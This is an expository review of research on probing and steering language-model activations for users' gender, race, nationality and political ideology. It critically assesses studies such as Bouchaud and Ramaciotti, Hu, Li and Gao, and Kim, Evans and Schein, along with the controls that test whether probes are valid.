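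Viegas (2024), in slides for a talk, asks whether such a probe has found "a world model or a word model". If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the socioeconomic probe predicts that the user is wealthy. The model might have drawn a conclusion about the owner, or "Rolls-Royce" might simply be associated with other words about money. In the 2025 study, Chen and colleagues edited the activations along the probe's direction for 120 user requests. They report that the edits had the same effects on the replies as stating the user's attributes in the prompt, and that the suggested items became gradually more expensive as they raised the user's apparent status. The direction therefore affects the output, but a push towards vocabulary about wealth could also make a model recommend expensive things, so the edits do not fully settle Viegas's question.

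Scores have been much lower on real conversations with chatbots than on the Reddit comments. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* trained probes and also asked a frontier model, Kimi K2.6, to state the user's gender. Kimi scored 58.6, against 49.8 for always choosing the largest group. People who want help with an email probably reveal less about themselves than people who comment on Reddit.

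Unlike the other studies, *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* distinguishes the user's actual gender from the gender the model appears to assume. It describes a decoder, which is not a linear probe, trained to predict user attributes from the activations of Llama models. On PRISM, a dataset of real conversations, the decoder's answers matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the gender the model appeared to assume 73% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the actual gender 56% of the time. This is what one would expect if the activations contain the model's own classification of the user, which is often wrong.

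### Stated identities, names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoided stereotypes in their training data by having imaginary users say who they were. They added 500 questions that revealed nothing about the user to the 2,500 dialogues, and translated a quarter of the prompts into ten languages. Across gender, race and class, the AUROC was 0.999 for Qwen, 0.995 for Magistral, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for OLMo, by far the smallest of the four models.

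A high score is not very surprising when a user has just written "I'm a woman", so tests of the same probes on other kinds of text are more informative. The probes stayed accurate when users mentioned a role, such as being a father, and when several turns of conversation followed the disclosure. They also worked on messages designed to be confusing, such as one in which a pregnant user describes a poor Black man who gave up his seat for her at a bus stop. These results are evidence against the probes tracking only particular words, and they suggest that, for stated attributes, the directions relate to the user rather than to other people mentioned in the text.

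The probes also transferred to names, which they had not been trained on. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 50 common first names for each sex from the US census, and 50 surnames each for Black and White Americans, and wrote 25 short introductions for each name. For Magistral, the gender probe reached an AUROC of 0.989 on the first names, and the race probe reached 0.984 on the surnames.

This is some of the uniformity that the probes in *It's How You Ask* lacked, but the two studies used names differently. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's users write little more than "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". In *It's How You Ask*, users sign their name at the end of a request for help with an email, a job application or a resignation letter. A name may shift the activation much more when the message contains little else.

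The results for jobs and tastes were weaker but still clear. The correlation between the gender probe's readings and the share of women in an occupation was 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral, close to the figure for Qwen. For tastes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used an earlier survey in which 398 Americans placed 59 items, such as steak, opera and motorcycles, on scales of gender, race and class. They took pairs of items that the respondents clearly ranked and checked whether the probe put them in the same order, which would happen half the time by chance. The GPT-OSS probes matched the respondents' order on 80.3% of pairs for gender and race and 68.3% for class. For race, agreement ranged from 60% of the food pairs to all of the name pairs. OLMo's race probe matched the respondents' order on exactly half of the vehicle pairs.

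The respondents were reporting cultural associations, so this result supports the stereotype interpretation more directly than the occupational figures do. In OLMo's training text, the share of women among the people described as playing a sport correlated at 0.78 with the probe's output for that sport, which further supports the interpretation that the probe recovers the gender writers ascribe to people. The two interpretations are hard to separate because writers' choices both follow stereotypes and spread them.

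It is less clear whether the readings for tastes are about the user. One test message is about enjoying "the rich, beefy flavor of a well-seasoned steak". The gender score might move towards "male" because the model has inferred something about the person eating, or because steak and men often appear together in text. The controls with the neighbours and the man at the bus stop helped to rule out the second kind of explanation for stated identities, but the messages about tastes have no such controls.

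Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also added the directions to the activations while the models were replying. When they steered along the gender direction, the models' guess at the user's first name changed between Max and Luna. For race, they asked whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, and the answers shifted from one country to the other as the steering grew stronger. They acknowledge that this example is stereotypical. It also doesn't establish what the race direction represents. The probe was trained on "I'm Black" and "I'm White", but a direction for African as opposed to European origin would produce the same shift. A choice between Atlanta and Lagos would have been more informative, since both answers fit a Black user.

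In the last experiments, the researchers placed a sport in the system prompt, as if the chatbot had remembered it from an earlier chat, and asked which of two jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, would suit the user. According to the paper's text, GPT-5 recommended the male job in 82.7% of cases after a male-associated sport and in 62.5% after a female-associated one. A figure caption instead describes these as shares of stereotypical recommendations. If the caption is right, GPT-5 recommended the female job in 62.5% of cases after a female-associated sport, and the gap in recommendations of the male job is about 45 percentage points instead of 20. When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context.

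Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that GPT-5 encodes gender implicitly and acts on it. Their evidence is entirely behavioural, because OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights, so nobody outside the company can train a probe on its activations. The behaviour shows that the sport changes the advice, but GPT-5 might link boxing to carpentry directly, without representing the user's gender. The evidence is more complete for GPT-OSS, because the researchers could both train probes on it and observe its recommendations. Given only a first name, it suggested dance and zumba about twice as often for female-sounding names, and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding ones. However, they did not edit the gender direction during the recommendation task to see whether the difference disappeared.

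### Race directions read as vocabulary

A probe's score doesn't show what its direction has in common with other things the model represents. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Shiyue Hu, Ruizhe Li and Yanjun Gao try to find this out by translating race directions into words. They trained probes on final-layer activations from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, averaged over all the tokens in a text.

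The translation method, called the logit lens, borrows the model's own last step, which multiplies the final activation by a matrix, W_U, to score the possible next tokens. Hu, Li and Gao put the probe's weights for a racial group, w, through the same multiplication:

z = W_U w

The tokens with the highest values in z are roughly those that would become more likely if someone added w to the final activation. The researchers listed the top 20 for each group.

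The first dataset, ToxiGen, consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them toxic. Each label names the group a statement is about, so the probes' accuracy doesn't measure how well they identify an individual's race. The probes picked the correct label from Asian, Black, Latino and Native American 75% to 78% of the time. Many of the top tokens fit the labels, such as "Korean" and "Taiwan" for Mistral's Asian direction and "tribes" and "indigenous" for Llama's Native American one.

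The full lists are harder to interpret. For Qwen's Black direction, the top 20 tokens contain no word for race and are mostly programming terms and unrelated words in several languages. For Llama's Latino direction, Hu, Li and Gao highlight "Mundo" and "_BORDER", but the same list includes "Buchanan", "City" and "cloak". A person therefore has to decide which tokens show what the direction means. Some of the unrelated tokens may come from weights that only cancel out irrelevant variation and need not correspond to any word.

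The second dataset, C-REACT, contains sentences from real clinical notes. Some mention race directly, as in "Pt is 42 yo AA female", where AA stands for African American. Others mention only a language or country, as in "Pt required a Spanish interpreter". Hu, Li and Gao trained separate probes on the two kinds of sentence. The direct probes were right 90% to 94% of the time and the indirect ones 76% to 82%, though the difference mostly disappears on a measure that gives small groups the same weight as large ones. The translated directions were quite different:

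| Label | Tokens from direct mentions | Tokens from indirect mentions |
|---|---|---|
| White | The Chinese character for "white" (Qwen only) | Russia, Moscow, Kremlin, Polish |
| Asian | Asian, Taiwan, Japanese | Chinese, Korea, Vietnam, Cambodia |
| Black or African American | African, black, slavery | Haiti, Caribbean, Nigeria, Cuba |

The Russian tokens probably come from the way people write clinical notes. Staff have a reason to record a patient's language if the patient needs an interpreter, and most White patients in an American hospital don't. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 White patients, of whom 960 speak English and 40 need an interpreter, including 30 who speak Russian. Nearly all the indirect sentences about White patients would come from those 40, and three-quarters of those sentences would mention Russian. A probe would only have to detect signs of Russia to separate these patients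 from Asian and Black patients. It would classify most of the sentences in the dataset correctly but would be useless for the 960 English speakers. On this reading, the probe detects a mix of cues, and the mix depends on which patients need an interpreter.

Hu, Li and Gao then looked for neurons that write to these directions. Each neuron in a layer's small neural network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by an amount that depends on the text. The researchers searched the last four layers for neurons whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as a race probe's weights, and kept those whose own top tokens seemed to fit the group.

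Neurons selected by their vocabulary can be ambiguous. One Qwen neuron on the list for Black has "blacklist" and the Chinese for "black-and-white" among its top tokens, so it may have more to do with the colour than with race. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) examines this ambiguity in Llama 3 8B. It copies the activation for an ambiguous "black" or "white" into a second prompt that asks the model to choose between "race" and "color", then measures which answer becomes more likely. In the aligned version of the model, the ambiguous words behaved much like colour words.

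To test whether the neurons matter, Hu, Li and Gao asked each model to infer a patient's race from an indirect sentence, choosing between White, Black or African American, and Asian. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, yet the probe trained on its activations for indirect mentions was correct about 80% of the time. The probe could therefore decode information about race that Llama's answers did not reflect. Qwen made only 36 errors, most of them also White patients classified as Asian, and Mistral made 21, most of them White patients classified as Black.

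The researchers then set the activations of selected neurons to large negative values on the sentences that the models had misclassified. With the mildest setting, after the neurons from the direct probes were changed, Qwen classified all of these sentences correctly, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%. With the strongest setting, 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable. Changing the neurons from the indirect probes had a smaller effect and left some of the original errors uncorrected.

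These corrections show that the neurons help to produce a particular answer, but not that they detect the patient's race. The neurons are close to the model's output, and Hu, Li and Gao describe the direct ones as closely tied to producing race labels. A model that can no longer answer "Asian" has two options left, and "White" is the obvious one for a sentence that mentions Russian. Among patients whom the model classified correctly, Qwen's "Asian" neurons from the direct probe were more active on average for White patients (6.04) than for Asian patients (3.86), possibly because every prompt lists "Asian" as an option.

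### When stereotypes outweigh a stated identity

Neplenbroek and colleagues built conversations in which the identity a user states can differ from the one stereotypes suggest. A simulated user opens with either a neutral greeting or a statement such as "Hello, I'm a woman", then asks for advice on six topics, which are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, like miso soup or beer. The researchers collected 404 such items, most from social science articles, and generated 14,000 conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

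The probes were trained only on the conversation openings, each followed by the dashboard study's sentence "I think the gender of this user is", or its equivalent for another attribute. They had one class for each group and one for "no information". The probes classified every opening correctly, but this was an easy test because every opening with a stated race contained a word such as "asian", "black" or "latina", and a probe could have succeeded by detecting those words. The later turns are a better test because the probes were never trained on text about hobbies or food.

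When users had not stated a race, six rounds of conversation on stereotypically Asian topics raised the share of "Asian" predictions from 7.4% to 98.8% in Gemma and from 0% to 24.6% in Llama. Stating an identity reduced the effect of stereotypes but did not always remove it. In Gemma, when White or non-binary users talked about another group's stereotypical interests, the probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated one in 24% to 39%. The same happened when users of other races had stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. Stereotypes had less effect in Llama, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

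The training labels for these probes came from what users said about themselves, so the probes' output at first reflects self-identification. By the end of the conversation, it can instead reflect the category a listener would assign based on stereotypes. An auditor who sees only the final score cannot tell which one it reflects.

The probe may instead be responding to the topic, since six messages about Korean and Japanese food fill the activation with Asian-related content. The added sentence asks about the user, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The models' replies provide some independent evidence. In Gemma, stereotypes about another gender increased mentions of that gender by 8 to 26 percentage points in replies to indirect requests, such as writing a social media bio with the user's pronouns, so the model was applying the wrong gender to the user. When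 users asked directly, "What is my gender?", the models generally did not name the stereotyped group.

### Non-binary and multiracial people

The experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues is one of the few to give non-binary users their own label. However, all the non-binary openings contained the word "non-binary", and the researchers found no stereotypical items for the group. They could therefore test whether a male or female stereotype overrides a stated non-binary identity, but not whether a model ever infers that someone is non-binary.

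In *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models*, Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić (2024) went further by using real speech. They collected 6,172 YouTube transcripts from 168 people whom Wikidata, a public database that anyone can edit, lists as cis women, cis men, trans women, trans men or non-binary. They trained probes on older models from the RoBERTa and DeBERTa families, which encode text and don't hold conversations. The probes were small neural networks, so a positive result does not show that a linear direction exists.

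The best probes scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, when they only had to distinguish cis men from cis women. When they had to distinguish all five groups, in equal numbers, nearly all the probes scored above 0.5 and the best reached about 0.7, compared with 0.2 for random guessing. The probes performed worst on cis women and non-binary people. In the strongest model, some speakers from every other group were misclassified as non-binary.

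This shows that the transcripts of the five groups differ in ways that these models encode, but the differences may not be about gender. The dataset has only six trans men and 13 trans women, and Knupleš and colleagues say they divided text segments between training and testing but don't mention separating them by speaker. If the same six men appear in both parts, a probe could do well on "trans man" by recognising the individuals. To limit this, the researchers masked each speaker's characteristic words, including catchphrases, which lowered the scores by only about 0.05, but a probe could still recognise a speaker's sentence structure. It could also use topic, since the trans and non-binary speakers talked more about gender identity and inclusion. Knupleš and colleagues also note that their labels come from Wikidata, not from the speakers, and may not match how the speakers identify.

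Models may also treat sex and gender as nearly the same thing. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) tests this without probes. It gives models a context that mentions a sex characteristic and measures how likely they are to continue with a gendered word. The largest models mostly linked male characteristics with men and female ones with women. If a probe's training data contains only people whose sex and gender match, its direction could represent either, and a high score would not show which. Data on trans people could help distinguish them, provided that the text sometimes mentions only one of the two.

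There is even less evidence about multiracial people. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's users are Black or White, and the probes in *Tracing the Latent Threads* and in the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues choose one group from a short list. None of these experiments includes a user who says she is both Black and White. A direct test would need such users and a separate probe for each group. It would also need to check later turns of the conversation, because a model could register both statements and still treat the user as belonging to only one group.

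## Reading nationality and political affiliation from activations

Unlike gender and race, nationality has a legal definition. A passport shows whether someone is a British citizen, so a nationality probe can be checked against a standard that few people dispute. But people seldom mention their passports when they write, so the probe has to rely on language, food, places and institutions. These only correlate with citizenship, although someone who thinks of nationality as a culture may count them as part of nationality.

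People choose to join a party, and most members can say which one they joined. "Left" and "right" are political positions whose meaning varies by country. For example, supporting tax-funded health care for everyone puts a politician on the left in the United States but is compatible with membership of any large party in Britain. Researchers also tend to measure political position on a scale, so a probe has to rank people correctly as well as place them on the correct side.

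### British and Chinese personas

*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (Jackson, Li and Edelstein, 2026) uses 270 research article introductions written by the model Gemma-3-4b-it, mostly about academic English and teaching in engineering. Each prompt combined one of 45 templates with one of six persona clauses, which described the author as British or Chinese and as a student or one of two kinds of postdoc. Each text is labeled with the nationality in its prompt, not the nationality of a human writer.

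Jackson and colleagues averaged the activations over only the generated tokens and trained a logistic regression probe on them. At layer 18 of 35, the probe was right 96.8% of the time in cross-validation and on all 54 texts held back for a final test. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 49.9%. A classifier that counted words and word pairs in the generated texts was right only 37.1% of the time in cross-validation and 46.3% on the held-back texts. The British and Chinese texts as a whole also did not differ significantly in sentence structure or hedging. They conclude that the model encodes national differences in rhetoric that barely appear in its writing.

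A simpler explanation is that the probe recovers the persona instruction. Attention carries information from the prompt into the activation at every generated token, so the prompt still influences the probe's input when its own tokens are left out. The word-counting classifier received only the output, while the probe had indirect access to a prompt that contained the answer.

The other results fit this explanation. Probes trained on one family of templates scored above 84% on another in five of six combinations, but every family used the same six persona clauses. The clause also specified the persona's role and language of instruction, and probes for these were right 94.0% and 88.4% of the time. In related work, *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that prompting models to adopt a liberal or conservative viewpoint changes how they represent common English words, and that patterns consistent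 with the persona form after about half of the layers.

The study's design may also explain why the word-counting classifier did worse than guessing. Each template produced three British and three Chinese texts. If one British text is in the test set, two British and three Chinese texts on the same topic may remain in the training set, so a classifier that relies on topic words tends to label the British text Chinese. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that the texts contain no national cues.

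Jackson and colleagues also looked for the individual tokens with the strongest readings, which included "recognised", "considerable" and "supervisory" for British personas, and "globalization", "international" and "consensus" for Chinese ones. The persona instruction may have influenced the choice of these words. The researchers could test this directly by feeding the finished texts back to the model without the persona clause and applying the probe again, but they do not report doing so. They also included no human-written texts and no intervention, and they acknowledge that they cannot show that the model uses the information.

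### Cultural statements from 22 countries

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used linear probes on Gemma-2-9B to predict which of 22 countries a statement was about. They assembled 4,334 statements about customs, food and daily life, some from an existing dataset and some written by GPT-4.1. For the probing test, they removed the most obvious cue by rewriting the statements without the names of countries, nationalities and places, so that "Canadian whisky" became "this whisky". The probes reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each country) of 53.2%, compared with about 4.5% for guessing.

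There was no instruction here for the probe to recover, but it may have relied heavily on vocabulary. Its score was above 30% at every layer, including the earliest, where activations still mostly reflect individual words. A phrase like "maple syrup" suggests Canada even when the text doesn't name the country.

Khanuja and colleagues point out that a very high score is practically impossible because many statements, such as "tea is popular", are true of several countries. England, Scotland and the United Kingdom are also separate classes, so a probe that predicts "United Kingdom" for a statement about Scotland is marked wrong, even though Scotland is part of the United Kingdom. The probe often confused neighbouring or culturally related countries.

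To see what the countries have in common, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an activation down into many features, only a few active at once. A feature for tea was active for 18 of the 22 countries, most strongly for England, China and Turkey. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil. China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand shared several features, including one for places in China. The features most specific to Russia concerned sanctions and international relations rather than food or customs, which probably reflects how the training text discusses Russia.

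A direction built from such features can carry information about a region without identifying a country. When Khanuja and colleagues steered the model towards Japan, its output also became more similar to their profiles of South Korea and China. For Egypt, they compared steering with naming the country in the prompt, and had two language models judge which text was more faithful to Egyptian culture. The judges preferred steering alone in 5 comparisons and naming alone in 11. When steering and naming were combined, the judges preferred the combination in 13 comparisons and naming alone in 5.

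These labels describe the subject of a statement, not its writer's citizenship. A French tourist's text about the olive harvest in Crete might get a reading of "Greek". Text with no national content can also get a reading. When prompts contained no cultural cue, 33.1% of Gemma's responses were closest to the United States profile and 26.9% to the United Kingdom's.

### Legislators' votes as political labels

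*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) took its political labels from DW-NOMINATE, which scores members of Congress by their votes. A statistical model takes a table of who voted yea or nay on each bill, gives every legislator a position, and adjusts the positions until they reproduce the votes as well as possible. Legislators who usually vote together end up close to each other. The paper used only the first dimension, which people read as liberal to conservative, and not the second, which captures other divisions, such as regional ones. Because the first dimension is whatever best explains the votes, its content can change when the parties start to disagree about something else.

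The researchers used all 552 people with scores for the Congress of 2019 to 2021, including the president. They asked a model to generate a statement by each politician and supplied the start of the answer, such as "In 2019, Kamala Harris said that". They then recorded the output of every attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step. They trained one probe per head, which meant 1,024 probes for Llama-2-7b-chat, with 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Each probe was a ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum to the scores while penalising large weights.

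The researchers trained the probes on half of the politicians, tested them on the other half and then swapped the halves. They scored the predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put people in exactly the right order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The best head reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these scores to between 0.864 and 0.885. Small neural networks did about as well as the linear probes, which supports the view that the information is linear. With shuffled labels, the best head still reached about 0.15, because the best of 1,024 probes will score somewhat above zero by chance.

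A correlation of 0.85 sounds like a fine-grained measure of ideology, but party membership alone could account for most of it. Suppose that the two parties are equal in size, that every Democrat is to the left of every Republican, and that the probe never confuses the parties. The overall correlation ρ then depends on the correlation r within each party:

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

A probe that separated the two parties but ordered the members of each at random would have a Spearman correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.854 corresponds to a within-party correlation of about 0.4, so the probe would be only moderately good at telling a centrist Democrat from a left-wing one. A rule that gave all Democrats one score and all Republicans another would reach 0.87 because of how Spearman correlation treats ties.

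Much of the information also comes from the politician's name. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Llama-2 and two newer models and got best scores of 0.83 to 0.88. When Nourji asked the models to spell each name backwards, a task with no political content, the best heads still scored 0.68 to 0.77, roughly what party alone would give. A model trained on many articles about Elizabeth Warren can recall that she is a Democrat, but that is different from inferring a stranger's politics from their writing.

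### News outlets, essays and interventions

Kim and colleagues tested whether the probes had learned more than facts about legislators by applying them, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 American news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, where panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst score articles. News outlets don't vote in Congress, so the direction must track something broader than voting records. It could still be tracking reputation, since the models' training data also includes a great deal of text about outlets such as Fox News.

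The essays are better evidence that the direction responds to content. Kim and colleagues applied a probe to each token as a model wrote about immigration or abortion. The readings were liberal where the text described the benefits of immigration and conservative where it described the problems. Because these essays presented both sides, the readings followed the viewpoint being described rather than a settled opinion of the model or its user. The researchers gave only examples and left a systematic evaluation to later work.

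Zero on the probe's scale also may not be politically neutral. Across 90 essays per model, the average reading was slightly conservative for all three models, from 0.05 to 0.14. But when the models completed statements beginning "I believe that" on the same nine issues, their text was rated on the liberal side on average. The prompts differed, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but an auditor should not take a small positive reading as evidence of a conservative slant.

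In the intervention experiments, the researchers added multiples of the probe weights to the outputs of the most predictive heads while the models wrote 1,134 short statements. GPT-4o rated the political slant of each statement, and its ratings of a sample closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The correlation between the multiple used and the rated slant was 0.61 in Llama-2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion and weakest for free speech and trust in science. Very large multiples made most of the text incoherent. Even a moderate intervention toward the right led a model to write that people should be able to marry whomever they choose regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

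The method also worked on two events that Llama-2 could not have read about. One was a law on nuclear energy. The model wrote in favour of the law whether it was steered left or right, but its arguments were about marginalised communities when steered left and about dependence on Russia and China when steered right. Memorised facts about politicians do not easily explain this result.

However, some heads that predicted ideology did not affect the output. In Llama-2, interventions in layers 1 to 21 shifted the slant (a correlation of 0.54), while interventions in layers 22 to 32 had no effect (−0.02), even though some of those later heads were among the best predictors. These interventions give no sign that the model used the political information in its later layers to determine the slant of its output.

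### Several kinds of left and right

American legislators are a poor sample for learning what a left–right direction consists of, because their positions on different issues are so closely correlated. In the invented example below, each person has an economic value and a cultural value, both ranging from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and three possible probes score each person.

| Person | Economic | Cultural | Equal mix | Economic only | Cultural only |
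|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic legislator | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Republican legislator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter for higher taxes and traditional values | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Voter for lower taxes and social change | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

All three probes fit the legislators perfectly, so the legislator data cannot show which is correct, but their scores for the two voters are completely different. Ridge regression would produce the equal mix, because it penalises large weights, and would give both voters the same score as someone with moderate views on everything.

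Language models appear to separate such dimensions. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) split left and right into four dimensions: economic (equality or markets), diplomatic (global or national), civil (liberty or authority) and societal (progress or tradition). One of their reasons was that France's National Front, commonly called far right, has supported left-leaning economic policies. They had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines, then looked for a direction for each dimension in eight open models.

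In layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing position. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. Hu and colleagues interpret this as the model confusing left and right in early layers and separating them later. The 0.85 correlation may partly reflect their method, which took the main axis of variation among the differences between paired statements. In several of the models, the same method classified statements with close to chance accuracy.

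Linear probes did much better, with average accuracies of 92% to 96%. Probes for a single left–right axis also did well on statements like those in the training data, but they were less accurate on statements from other sources. The four separate probes stayed accurate on those statements, which supports using several directions. However, some of the new statements came from the same online political quiz that had supplied the definitions of the four dimensions, which made the test easier.

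Political scientists who study Europe often place parties on two axes, one economic and one cultural. The cultural axis runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) places Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties on both axes. The parties' votes alone accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation on these axes.

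### Other parliaments and languages

Kim and colleagues also tried their American probes on 411 parties worldwide. In Llama-2, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with a standard left–right measure based on party manifestos. The correlation was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or even negative in some other countries. The figures for individual countries are rough because most have only a handful of sizeable parties. Still, the four countries with high correlations all have plenty of political coverage in English.

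Training new probes on foreign politicians has limited benefit. Nourji trained probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, using scores that political scientists had computed from their votes in the same way as DW-NOMINATE. The best heads reached only 0.42 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for members of Congress from the same years, so the time period doesn't explain the low results. The models' training data may have contained too little about most European members, or the main division in that parliament may not match the American one well.

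Probes tended to do best on the same heads for both parliaments, and the two rankings of heads had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. Nourji takes this as evidence of partly shared structure. But two probes can use different directions in the same head's activations, so the rankings don't show that the model places Europeans on an American scale.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested a direction across languages. They first gave seven models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. The test uses responses to 62 statements to place respondents on an economic and a social axis. Larger models generally gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, especially in English, but answers differed significantly by language in every model. Aya-Expanse-8B, for example, scored as right-wing and authoritarian in Turkish.

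They then computed a difference-in-means direction from English texts labelled liberal or conservative and added it to 256 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. This shifted the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French as well as in English, which is fairly direct evidence that the languages share some political representation. At one setting, however, pushing towards liberal answers raised the average number of unusable responses in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8, and pushing towards conservative answers raised it in Romanian from 2.9 to 25.6. In English the number stayed below 2. With so many answers missing, the size of the shift in Turkish and Romanian is hard to interpret.

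Later studies of models' answers also suggest that a model's political leanings are partly shared across languages. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), five models stayed on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, although their exact positions moved. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds shifts of about 0.5 to 0.8 points between languages, too small in most cases to change the order of the political personas the models played. It therefore treats language as a factor in the measurement, not as proof that models reason differently in each political culture. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) extends this kind of testing to 50 countries.

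Gurgurov and colleagues describe the Political Compass as a Western-centric framework, and translating its statements doesn't change which answers count as left-wing. A direction could therefore shift a model's answers consistently in 14 languages and still correspond poorly to the main political division in some of the places where people speak them.

### From legislators to voters

The probes in these studies were trained on politicians or on texts written to express an ideology. Ordinary voters differ from members of Congress in two ways that matter for probing. Hardly any of them have a public record that a model could recall from their name, so the model has to infer their politics from what they write. They also combine positions more freely, because no party whip tells them how to vote.

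Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. Zhang, in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered models along directions learned from DW-NOMINATE and measured the effect on several political tasks. According to Nourji, the directions also worked for detecting political bias in text but not for simulating people's voting preferences. A direction that captures how liberal or conservative a text sounds may do little to help predict how its author votes.

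A high reading for an American user is evidence that the text resembles what the model associates with conservative politicians and media. It does not show that the user is a registered Republican or that she holds conservative views on an issue she hasn't mentioned. Testing the probe on survey data that record people's own party and opinions would check those claims better than testing it on more legislators.

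Outside the United States, even the claim about resemblance needs local evidence. A Polish user who wants generous child benefits and a ban on abortion holds a combination of views familiar in Poland. Few members of the US Congress hold both views, so her score from a probe trained on Congress depends largely on how the training happened to weight the two issues.

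## How wording, sample and controls change a probe's score

A probe's score depends on the model, but also on how flexible the probe is, how many of the test texts contain a cue, and how the researchers worded the examples that define the two groups. The last two can change a score more than swapping one model for another. Researchers still usually report the score as a fact about the model.

### Random labels as a control

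A flexible enough probe can learn labels that the model doesn't represent, by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers still check for this with the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The random labels played no part in the model's training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

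Suppose a dataset has 100 first names, half common among women and half among men, with 25 short introductions for each. For the control task, a researcher labels each name by tossing a coin, so all of Connor's introductions might get the label 1 and all of Emily's the label 0. She trains two probes on 20 introductions per name and tests them on the other five.

| Probe | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on coin-toss labels | Selectivity |
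|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 94% | 4 points |
| B | 97% | 62% | 35 points |

Probe A predicts gender slightly better than probe B, but it predicts the meaningless coin-toss labels almost as well as it predicts gender, so it may have memorised the names. Memorisation is a much weaker explanation for probe B's score. The researcher could also test both probes on names that never appeared in training, where no probe can predict the coin-toss labels. This objection does not apply to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results for names, because they trained their probes on stated identities, not names.

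Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern when they predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, a language model of the time. A linear probe reached an accuracy of 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Results like these are a good reason to prefer linear probes. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

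Later work questioned how to interpret the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word the same label in every context, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The random task therefore rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe learned random labels with 74.48% accuracy. By this control, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests.

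A more serious limitation for demographic probes is that they can pass the control by reading a real feature other than the intended one. Jackson and colleagues' nationality probe did no better than guessing on shuffled labels, but it could still have been recovering the persona instruction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but this claims too much unless further evidence rules out other properties that predict the same labels.

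When researchers suspect that a probe relies on a particular feature, such as occupation, they can use a different control, which shuffles the real labels among texts that share that feature. Suppose 80 of 100 texts by nurses are labelled "woman", as are 20 of 100 texts by engineers. A probe that detects only occupation is right 80% of the time. It would be right about 50% of the time if every text had a random label, so comparing the two scores would suggest that it had learned something about gender. But if the real labels are shuffled among the nurses and, separately, among the engineers, the probe still scores 80%, which shows that its score came from occupation alone. A probe that also detected pronouns might score 95% on the real labels and 80% on the shuffled ones.

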